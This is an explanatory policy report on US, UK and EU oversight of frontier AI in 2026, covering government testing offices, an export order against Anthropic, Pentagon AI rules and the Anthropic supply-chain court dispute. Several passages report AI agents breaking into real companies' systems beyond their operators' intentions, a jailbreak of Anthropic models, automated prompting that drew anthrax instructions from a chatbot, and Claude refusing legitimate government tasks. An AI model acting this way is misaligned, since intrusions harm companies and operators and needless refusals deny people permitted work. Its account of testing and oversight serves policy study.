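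The order does not mention CAISI and gives the Commerce Department only a right to be consulted, through the director of NIST. People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. That description overlooks CAISI's work, but it shows how little attention the work had attracted. CAISI's mandate covers unclassified tests, so it could not have run the secret benchmarks without a change to its duties. But secrecy did not require the order to leave out biological and chemical weapons, which CAISI does test for. A model that would help someone make a virus but is mediocre at hacking could fall below the threshold.

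Another limit of the hacking tests is that they measure what a model can do, not whether it will do things nobody asked for. The agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 would probably have done well on a test of hacking ability. A high score would have given the government reason to be careful with them, but it would not have shown that they would attack a real company while trying to complete an exercise.

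The Congressional Research Service points out further weaknesses. A major developer might decline to take part, or 30 days might be too short to find the problem. The order relied on money agencies already had, and the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its next budget. Collecting sensitive details about models in one place would also make the government a more attractive target for spies.

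According to the Congressional Research Service, agencies would also use the review period to explore how a model might help with attack as well as defence. Three days after the order, Trump told the national security agencies to speed up their own use of AI and to make the best frontier models widely available to their staff. The NSA therefore has reasons besides safety to want early access to models.

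### Eighteen days in June

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing one. That clause does not take away powers the government has under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) gives the fullest account. Security researchers at Amazon, which also develops AI models, reportedly found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. About a day later, on 12 June, Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei that Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

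The letter did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting them down for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were American. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the national security concern. Rasser adds that it remained unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's findings.

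Export law was a poor fit for the problem. A jailbreak that lets a criminal use a model to attack a hospital works as well for someone in Ohio as for someone in Moscow. A licence rule based on nationality would have protected against only some of these criminals, even if Anthropic had been able to apply it exactly. The order also let Anthropic's American staff keep using the models inside the company, so it did nothing about the risk of an intelligence explosion.

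CAISI had the technical skill to help but seems to have had little influence. Transformer reports that CAISI apparently tested the model days before it went offline and that its director, Fall, was briefed on what the model could do. The decision came from a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Lutnick, who signed the letter, appears to have had less influence. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, when the models were already down. Bessent, who had passed on Amazon's warning, then joined Wiles in pressing the Commerce Department to help Anthropic restore access.

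#### Was it legal?

The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its "deemed export" rules, under which showing certain controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. A foreigner who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but not the model. According to a *Harvard Law Review* analysis that Rasser cites, the software never leaves the American server. It is unsettled whether the law covers this kind of access. If it does, the government could require a licence for almost any online AI service with foreign customers.

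Members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department on 18 June to ask which power it had used. They asked whether the department's letter was an "is informed" notice, in which the department tells one company that it needs a licence that others may not need. They also asked how the department distinguished Anthropic's models from other advanced ones, so that developers could judge whether theirs might be next. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, filed the first lawsuit, arguing that the government had exceeded its legal authority.

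Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 30 June, returning what most customers had lost. The restoration did not settle whether the government could do the same thing again.

Politics may also have played a part in the June order. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on military use of its models, and some people would call the order retaliation. Without relying on that theory, Rasser argues that even a sound technical case needs a fair process, and that the government took one company's word about another. The administration also made an ad hoc decision about OpenAI that summer, delaying GPT 5.6 before approving it.

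The June order could change how companies treat the voluntary tests. A developer that lets the NSA examine a model now knows that a bad result might lead to a shutdown. It may show the government less, or it may cooperate early to avoid a similar order. The Congressional Research Service raises the order's effect on companies' compliance as a question for Congress, but the effect is not yet known.

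### Secret tests, public promises and a new coordinator

The White House finished the voluntary framework required by Executive Order 14409 by its deadline at the start of August. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, notes that rogue AI agents had broken into real companies only weeks earlier. Developers can still choose whether to take part in the framework's hacking tests.

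The public has not seen the White House framework for testing AI models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had not released it. The non-profit Protect Democracy had already sued federal agencies for information about the framework, and *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported allegations that it could serve to hide corruption. The government agreed in September to produce documents. But in November, Cairncross's office declined to hand over key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

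The refusal does not show that the tests are corrupt or bad. A government has good reason to keep the questions on a hacking test secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass, or to score just below the threshold. The case for keeping the procedure secret seems weaker, because outsiders could learn who sees the results and what happens after a model crosses the threshold without learning any of the questions.

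#### What the companies promised

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control it asks for at any company that trains and deploys frontier models:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical risks and makes sure the models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
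- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The Accord is in some ways broader than the executive order. It covers biology and chemistry as well as hacking, mentions alignment, and applies while a company is still training a model, before anyone outside the company can use it. But the government tests nothing under the Accord. Each company chooses how to run its own controls, and the Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor whether companies kept their commitments.

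Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that companies were taking responsibility. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the Accord as making self-regulation the government's official response to the year's safety failures. The Accord's text leaves room for the government to turn the four layers into law later. The promises would be easier to test if the companies published their auditors' findings, because outsiders could then compare the companies.

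#### A force for coordination

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Its job is to coordinate federal AI policy and deal with industry and public groups, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). That month Trump also gave Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the informal title of AI czar and the task of coordinating efforts across government departments to keep America's lead in AI.

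Coordination was a weakness in June, when the officials handling Anthropic's models disagreed with one another. But the Force's announced purpose is wider than safety, and the White House's AI policy website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, opens with the statement that America is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win it. The White House told the Associated Press that Trump had also asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI's risks.

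The various arrangements differ more in what they examine than in what they can compel.

| Arrangement | What it covers | What it can compel from AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's testing agreements | Hacking, biological and chemical risks, in unclassified tests | Nothing. Companies can decline a test or ignore the result |
| Executive Order 14409 and the August framework | Hacking ability, in classified tests | Nothing. The order gives instructions to federal agencies, not to developers |
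| The September Accord | Companies' own controls, audits and board oversight | Nothing in law |
| The Super Intelligence Force | Coordination of federal policy | Nothing that the administration has announced |
| An export licence order, as in June | Foreign persons' access to a named model | A halt to that access, if export law covers models that run on American servers |

A developer could refuse every voluntary request in the table and still release its model. Only an export order like the one in June might stop it.

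### Closer to the White House

CAISSI's place in the government changed again in the autumn. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there.

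Critics fear that political appointees could now alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that advises on science policy, told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Testers have to be able to report that a popular American model can help make a weapon, even when the president wants good news about American AI.

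Others think officials who work near the president will have more influence, and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the office's leaders closer to decisions. The events of June support this view. CAISI apparently tested one of Anthropic's models before the shutdown, but the people who made the decision worked elsewhere and hardly used its work.

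The office had little independence even before the autumn change. No statute sets out its duties, and it has always belonged to a department whose head serves the president. The White House removed Burns in April and stopped most of the reports in June, months before the change. Around April, Lutnick had also invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the office, according to the report that Reuters relayed. The autumn change looks more like an open acknowledgment of White House control than the start of it.

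Both readings could also be true. CAISSI's staff could gain a voice in decisions and lose the freedom to tell the public when officials ignore them. That tradeoff may be acceptable to a president who wants good private advice, but it is worse for everyone else, because outsiders can no longer tell whether a released model passed or failed. Renewed publishing or a larger budget would be some evidence that the move had helped. As of early November, CAISSI had stopped publishing and its budget was still $10 million.

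### What reformers would change

Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with its own funding and a new legal power to act in emergencies, designed for AI instead of borrowed from export law. Its remedies would be proportionate to the problem. In a case like the one in June, that might mean giving a company a few days to fix a jailbreak, or switching off the model's hacking abilities in the meantime. The same process would apply to every developer, and eventually the United States and its allies would recognise one another's reviews.

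The usual objection is that companies would capture such an agency, or that a president would use it against opponents. Rasser replies that this is already happening without an agency, because in June an unverified claim from one company led the government to shut down another company's product. He is right that the present system is open to capture, but an agency could be captured too. CAISI had expert staff, and the White House still dismissed its director in four days. Rasser's agency would need protections that CAISI lacks. For example, Congress could require it to publish its reasons for restricting a model and let the developer appeal to a court.

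The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, proposes smaller changes that would leave Executive Order 14409 in place. It mainly objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider is in a position to notice if the standard is wrong.

Liu would have the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, to assess the models first. Government agencies would still make the final decision, much as they already approve cloud computing services after an outside assessor has examined them. The research centres have secure buildings and experienced staff, and they depend on money from the government rather than from AI companies. However, several already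 work with the agencies whose judgement they would be checking. They would probably be good at finding technical mistakes, but less willing to challenge a decision their sponsors badly wanted.

Her other proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access to a powerful model is valuable for security and for business. Under the order, there is no published rule to cite for an electricity company that does not get early access, or for a competitor who suspects that a partner was chosen for its political connections. Publishing criteria would cost little and would reveal nothing about the secret tests.

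Liu's changes would make the government's judgement of a model more reliable, but a company could still ignore it. Rasser's would give the government power to act on its judgement, which would be dangerous if that judgement were no better than in June. The proposals would therefore work better together, although Liu's would be much easier to adopt because they need no new power over companies.

Congress has considered strengthening the existing office instead. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee worked on in June, would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. It would also order a study of moving the office out of NIST. Some legislators have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is to promote economic growth, which can conflict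 with finding fault in a valuable product. The broader draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million and have the office license independent auditors. Frontier companies would have to hire these auditors but would not have to follow their advice.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer in July that nothing might happen until "some scary thing happens", and that there might then suddenly be a lot of interest in strengthening CAISI. The security failures that companies disclosed in the following months were a fair test of that prediction. The White House responded with the Accord and the Force, but neither gave the testers any new power.

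## What has happened to responsible AI in the armed forces?

The Pentagon wrote most of its rules for responsible AI between 2020 and 2023. Its leaders already described AI as a competition with China, and they presented the rules as part of competing well. Since 2025 their successors have halved the office that independently checks weapons, put speed ahead of caution, and demanded that AI companies permit every lawful use of their models. When Anthropic refused, the department tried to cut it off from the whole defence industry.

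### Rules written for a competition

In February 2020 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, adopted five ethical principles for AI. The principles came from an advisory board chaired by Eric Schmidt, who also led the commission that would soon warn Congress about China.

- **Responsible:** people use judgement and care, and remain answerable for what AI does.
- **Equitable:** the department tries to minimise unintended bias.
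- **Traceable:** staff understand how a system works and can audit its data and methods.
- **Reliable:** each system has a defined use, and the department tests it for that use throughout its life.
- **Governable:** people can notice unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

Esper said at the time that the United States had to adopt AI faster to keep its strategic position, and he saw no conflict between faster adoption and the principles. A plan published in 2022 turned the principles into tasks for particular offices. One of its six headings was "warfighter trust", on the theory that troops would rely on AI only if training and testing gave them good reason to.

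The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, says that autonomous weapons must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording neither bans such weapons nor requires a person to approve each shot. The directive still has force because senior officials must approve many weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, both before development and again before use. It also requires realistic tests. The deputy secretary can waive the senior officials' review when the military need is urgent.

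The State Department then sought similar commitments from other countries through its 2023 Political Declaration on military AI. More than fifty countries endorsed the declaration, though not China or Russia, and it is not legally binding.

### How "reliable" becomes a test

Suppose an army wants software that spots tanks in drone video. To meet the principle of reliability, the army first has to specify which tanks the software should spot, from what height, and in what terrain and weather. Testers then need footage that the developers did not use in training. They also have to count missed tanks separately from buses mistaken for tanks, because the first mistake endangers soldiers and the second endangers civilians.

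A single accuracy score doesn't show how often the software's alerts will be false, because that also depends on how common the targets are. Suppose the software finds 95% of tanks and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles. On a road where 10 of every 1,000 vehicles are tanks, it will flag nine or ten tanks and about twenty other vehicles, so about two out of three alerts will be false. In an armoured column where half the vehicles are tanks, only about 2% of alerts will be false. An officer who has seen the software work well against the column could trust it far too much on the road.

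Rare errors also take a lot of testing to rule out. To be 95% confident that the software mistakes fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank, testers need to show it about 3,000 civilian vehicles without a mistake. Snow or camouflage would need separate tests. A new version of the software may fail in new ways, so the testers would have to start again.

### Putting speed first

In May 2025 Pete Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to 46 people, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. Congress had created the office in 1983 so that somebody other than a weapon's sponsors would judge whether it worked in realistic conditions. Hegseth said the cuts would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. The army, navy and air force still test their own weapons and have plenty of expertise, but they also want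 the weapons they are testing.

Hegseth's AI strategy followed in January 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". His remark that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" comes from this document, which also gives several practical orders:

- The military should be able to use the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release.
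- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
- The main AI projects must report how quickly they deploy systems, and future funding will depend mostly on how much people use a system and its effect on missions.
- Within 180 days, every contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use".

The strategy has a passage on responsible AI, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It rejects models with ideological "tuning" and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. It does not discuss testing a system for a defined purpose, auditing it or being able to switch it off, which made up most of what the department meant by responsible AI in 2020.

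Defense One (2026) interprets the strategy as treating responsible AI and ethics as "blockers" to eliminate, but the text is less clear. Its sentence about blockers mentions "test and evaluation and certification", which could mean either that tests are blockers or that something is blocking tests. The strategy doesn't repeal the 2020 principles or mention Directive 3000.09, but it orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with its own instructions. The directive's reviews are department policy, so the new board could presumably waive them too. The strategy gives no task to the staff who were supposed to carry out the 2022 plan, while the AI office they belonged to has to measure speed.

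The 30-day target is reasonable for a chatbot that drafts memos, but it would be very hard to meet for the tank-spotting software if each new version needed thousands of fresh trials in several kinds of terrain. The strategy relies instead on field experiments, with feedback "within days not years". That is a good way to find frequent, harmless mistakes. A mistake that happens once in a thousand vehicles may not appear for weeks, and it could first be noticed when a bus is misidentified as a tank and hit.

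#### Does testing cost lives or save them?

Some officers and officials defend testing on purely military grounds. A commander who doesn't trust a system will leave it switched off, which wastes the money spent on it. Trusting a bad system is worse. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the batteries worked largely automatically and that their crews had learned to trust the software. Crews can learn when that trust is justified from tests in realistic conditions, with friendly aircraft overhead.

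The case for speed is that soldiers also die while they wait for equipment. According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has argued that the Pentagon has long used too little AI. In 2005 US Marines in Iraq asked for more than a thousand vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, but the Pentagon did not buy such vehicles in large numbers until 2007. That delay was mostly in ordering the vehicles rather than testing them, so it is better evidence against slow purchasing than against testing.

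Both arguments can be right about different systems. If a new system would save four soldiers a month, twelve more soldiers will die if testing delays it by three months. A test with a one-in-ten chance of finding a fatal flaw is worth that delay only if the flaw would have killed more than 120 people. A flaw in a device that jams roadside bombs would rarely kill that many. A flaw in targeting software that an entire army uses might, because it would be in every copy. An army can also reduce the harm from waiting by giving a system to a few units while the tests continue.

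### The two limits Anthropic would not drop

The "any lawful use" clause led to a public fight with Anthropic. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The department gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

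In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction. The company gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Dario Amodei argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough. On weapons, he said Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be.

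His second reason closely resembles the Pentagon's own principle of reliability. A use can be lawful even though nobody has shown that the system is good enough for it. The department could answer that deciding this is its job, and that it has testers and a directive for the purpose. That answer has been less convincing since the department halved its testing office and set up a board to waive requirements.

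Anthropic had no technical means to enforce its limits on Claude or see how the military used it. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the purposes Anthropic prohibited. The immediate dispute was therefore over who had the right to decide how the military could use Claude.

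#### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

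Amodei replied that the company could not "in good conscience" agree, though he repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and forbade anyone who did business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as payroll.

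#### The department's reasons

Michael set out the reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March, after the announcement. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also accused the company of demanding a say in operations. He later explained that its leaders had told officials in December that they would have to call the company for an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to it. Michael also complained that Anthropic had become increasingly hostile in the press.

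The memo makes more sense as an argument about dependence than about sabotage. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential technology. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, and filed a brief supporting the department. A commander can't stop during an attack to call a software company, but that is a reason to buy from another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to make easier.

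Personal dislike may also have played a part. Rasser notes that Michael publicly called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". The June export order targeted Amodei's company.

### Two courts disagree

The department had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the label did not fit the law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system.

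The technical evidence badly damaged the department's case. Once Claude is running on a military system, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. Government lawyers eventually stopped relying on the risk of a remote shutdown and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update, but the department and its cloud suppliers test each new version before the military uses it. Lin also pointed to an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. By April, according to news reports she cited, the NSA was using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

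The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the other label, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. The judges weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September the court upheld the label by two votes to one.

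*Appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority concluded the department had applied the label because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because the company supported regulation. In giving their reasons, the judges also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that there had been a dispute over whether the contract barred its use in an ongoing overseas operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

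Claude's refusal of some tasks is the department's best technical point, because a model that declines a legitimate order in battle is also unreliable. According to Lin's ruling, Claude refused tasks at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. Testing can find such faults without anyone having to decide whether the supplier is an enemy.

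Lin's decision lifted the government-wide ban and the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. The Washington decision still let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on those systems. Even Lin had said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, reports that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was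 likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

#### Life without Claude

The military began moving its classified work off Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. In September, Michael said that about 90% of this work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that relying on one company's model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, which is sensible, since any supplier can fall behind or fail.

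Michael also said that users of Maven, a military system for analysing intelligence and finding targets, liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster". Neither remark shows which model makes fewer mistakes. The remaining suppliers have seen what happened to a company that said its model was not ready for a particular use, so a supplier with similar doubts now has a commercial reason not to voice them. That would make the department's own tests more important.

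### The summits on military AI

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague, about sixty governments, including the United States and China, supported a general call for responsible use. A similar number, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024.

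At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text. Those endorsing it included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China declined. The text set out twenty non-binding principles covering human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing.

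Much of the text repeated what the United States had asked other countries to accept in 2023. The summit took place less than four weeks after Hegseth's strategy, which may help explain the American refusal, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves more than their adversaries did. Ukraine had more reason than most to fear that, since it was at war and already using AI in its drones, but it still endorsed the text. Because the principles aren't binding, its endorsement is weak evidence of how it would act if a limit put it at a disadvantage on the battlefield.

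## What have other governments built, and can rivals agree on safety?

Britain checks advanced AI much as the United States does, by asking companies to let it test their models, but it spends more on this work and publishes more of the results. The European Union has passed a law that it can enforce with fines. Japan, South Korea and India have institutes that mostly write guidance and do research. But America's main rival in AI is China, and a safety agreement that left it out would do little to calm fears of a race. Washington and Beijing have begun to talk about AI safety but have put very little in writing.

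### Britain's institute changes its name and drops some subjects

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park, which China also attended. The idea came from a meeting that year with Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even the three executives. He wanted the institute to study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, The Independent reported.

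In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that succeeded Sunak's, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, described a new team on criminal misuse, shared with the interior ministry, and a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. The institute would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images, but would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same announcement Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

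Kyle and Hogarth may have been right about most of the staff's daily work, but a study of whether hiring software marks down older applicants was within Sunak's remit and had no obvious place in Kyle's. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute objected instead to the defence partnership. It warned that frontier models have security holes, so putting them into military systems could make a country less safe.

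The institute's remit still included loss of control. Ten days after Munich, ministers told Parliament that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In 2026 the institute was still researching alignment, whether models can copy themselves or evade control, and how people might oversee a somewhat misaligned model. Kyle (2025) didn't mention a race when he justified the name change to the Commons science committee. He said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as weapons and crime. He did not give the institute the American office's job of arguing against other countries' regulations.

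#### Money and access

Britain's AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million a year, several times what Congress gives its American counterpart. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority use of publicly funded computers worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, nearly two years' funding at the existing rate (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026)). The Treasury argued that Britain would get the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure and businesses could withstand AI-enabled threats. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wanted Britain to lead the world in AI safety and security, so competitive national pride can apparently also motivate a government to fund testing.

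The British institute gets early access to leading models. When Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States that could test it, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. It found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would need about 20 hours. Its staff have found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model they have tested. In one session described by The Star, testers used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. The institute sends such findings to the companies, which try to fix the problem.

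The institute also publishes trends that outsiders could not easily measure. Its first public overview, in December 2025, drew on two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). In May 2026 it reported that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. In a later comparison of closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download, the AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This is useful evidence about how long an American lead lasts, and it comes from a body that sells no models, but it covers only hacking.

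#### Testing without power

British testers can't demand access, delay a release or order a fix. The Star reports that they also receive no information about how companies train and build their top models, although their institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Perhaps companies explain their methods in general terms but withhold the details. The institute also keeps much of its own research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies.

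In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). In September Parliament's human rights committee asked for a new oversight body (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British arrangements. Britain has no legal right of access to models, no independent check on companies' safety claims, no duty to report incidents, no power to stop a dangerous system and no controls on models that companies use only internally.

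Britain's access to advanced models depends on Washington as well as on the companies. According to MLex, the Commons science committee concluded in July that even an ally could cut Britain off, citing recent American restrictions on these models. The June export order against Anthropic applied to foreign persons anywhere, which on its face included British government testers. The order was meant to protect American security, but it could have shut out some of the people best able to find the flaw that prompted it.

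The institute has also had an incident of the kind it studies. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament, listed it with OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations whose AI agents had gone beyond their operators' intentions that summer. The institute reported the incident, although British law does not require anyone to do so.

On 29 November the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also said that present safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof these would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham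 warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham asked them to publish the letter. By then, their American colleagues had stopped publishing their research. The letter shows that the British institute still warns about loss of control with "security" in its name, but it gives people who worry about bias less reassurance.

### Europe writes a law, then hesitates

European officials can demand some of what British testers have to request. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties according to how people use a system and, for the largest models, how powerful they are.

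The Act classes software that sorts job applications, for example, as high-risk. Before putting it on the European market, a company must assess the risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical records and make sure a person can oversee the results. Separate duties cover frontier models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it. That developer must test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

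The European Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Since August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents, test a model, require changes and restrict sales. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. A company could still choose not to sell in Europe, but it would give up a very large market.

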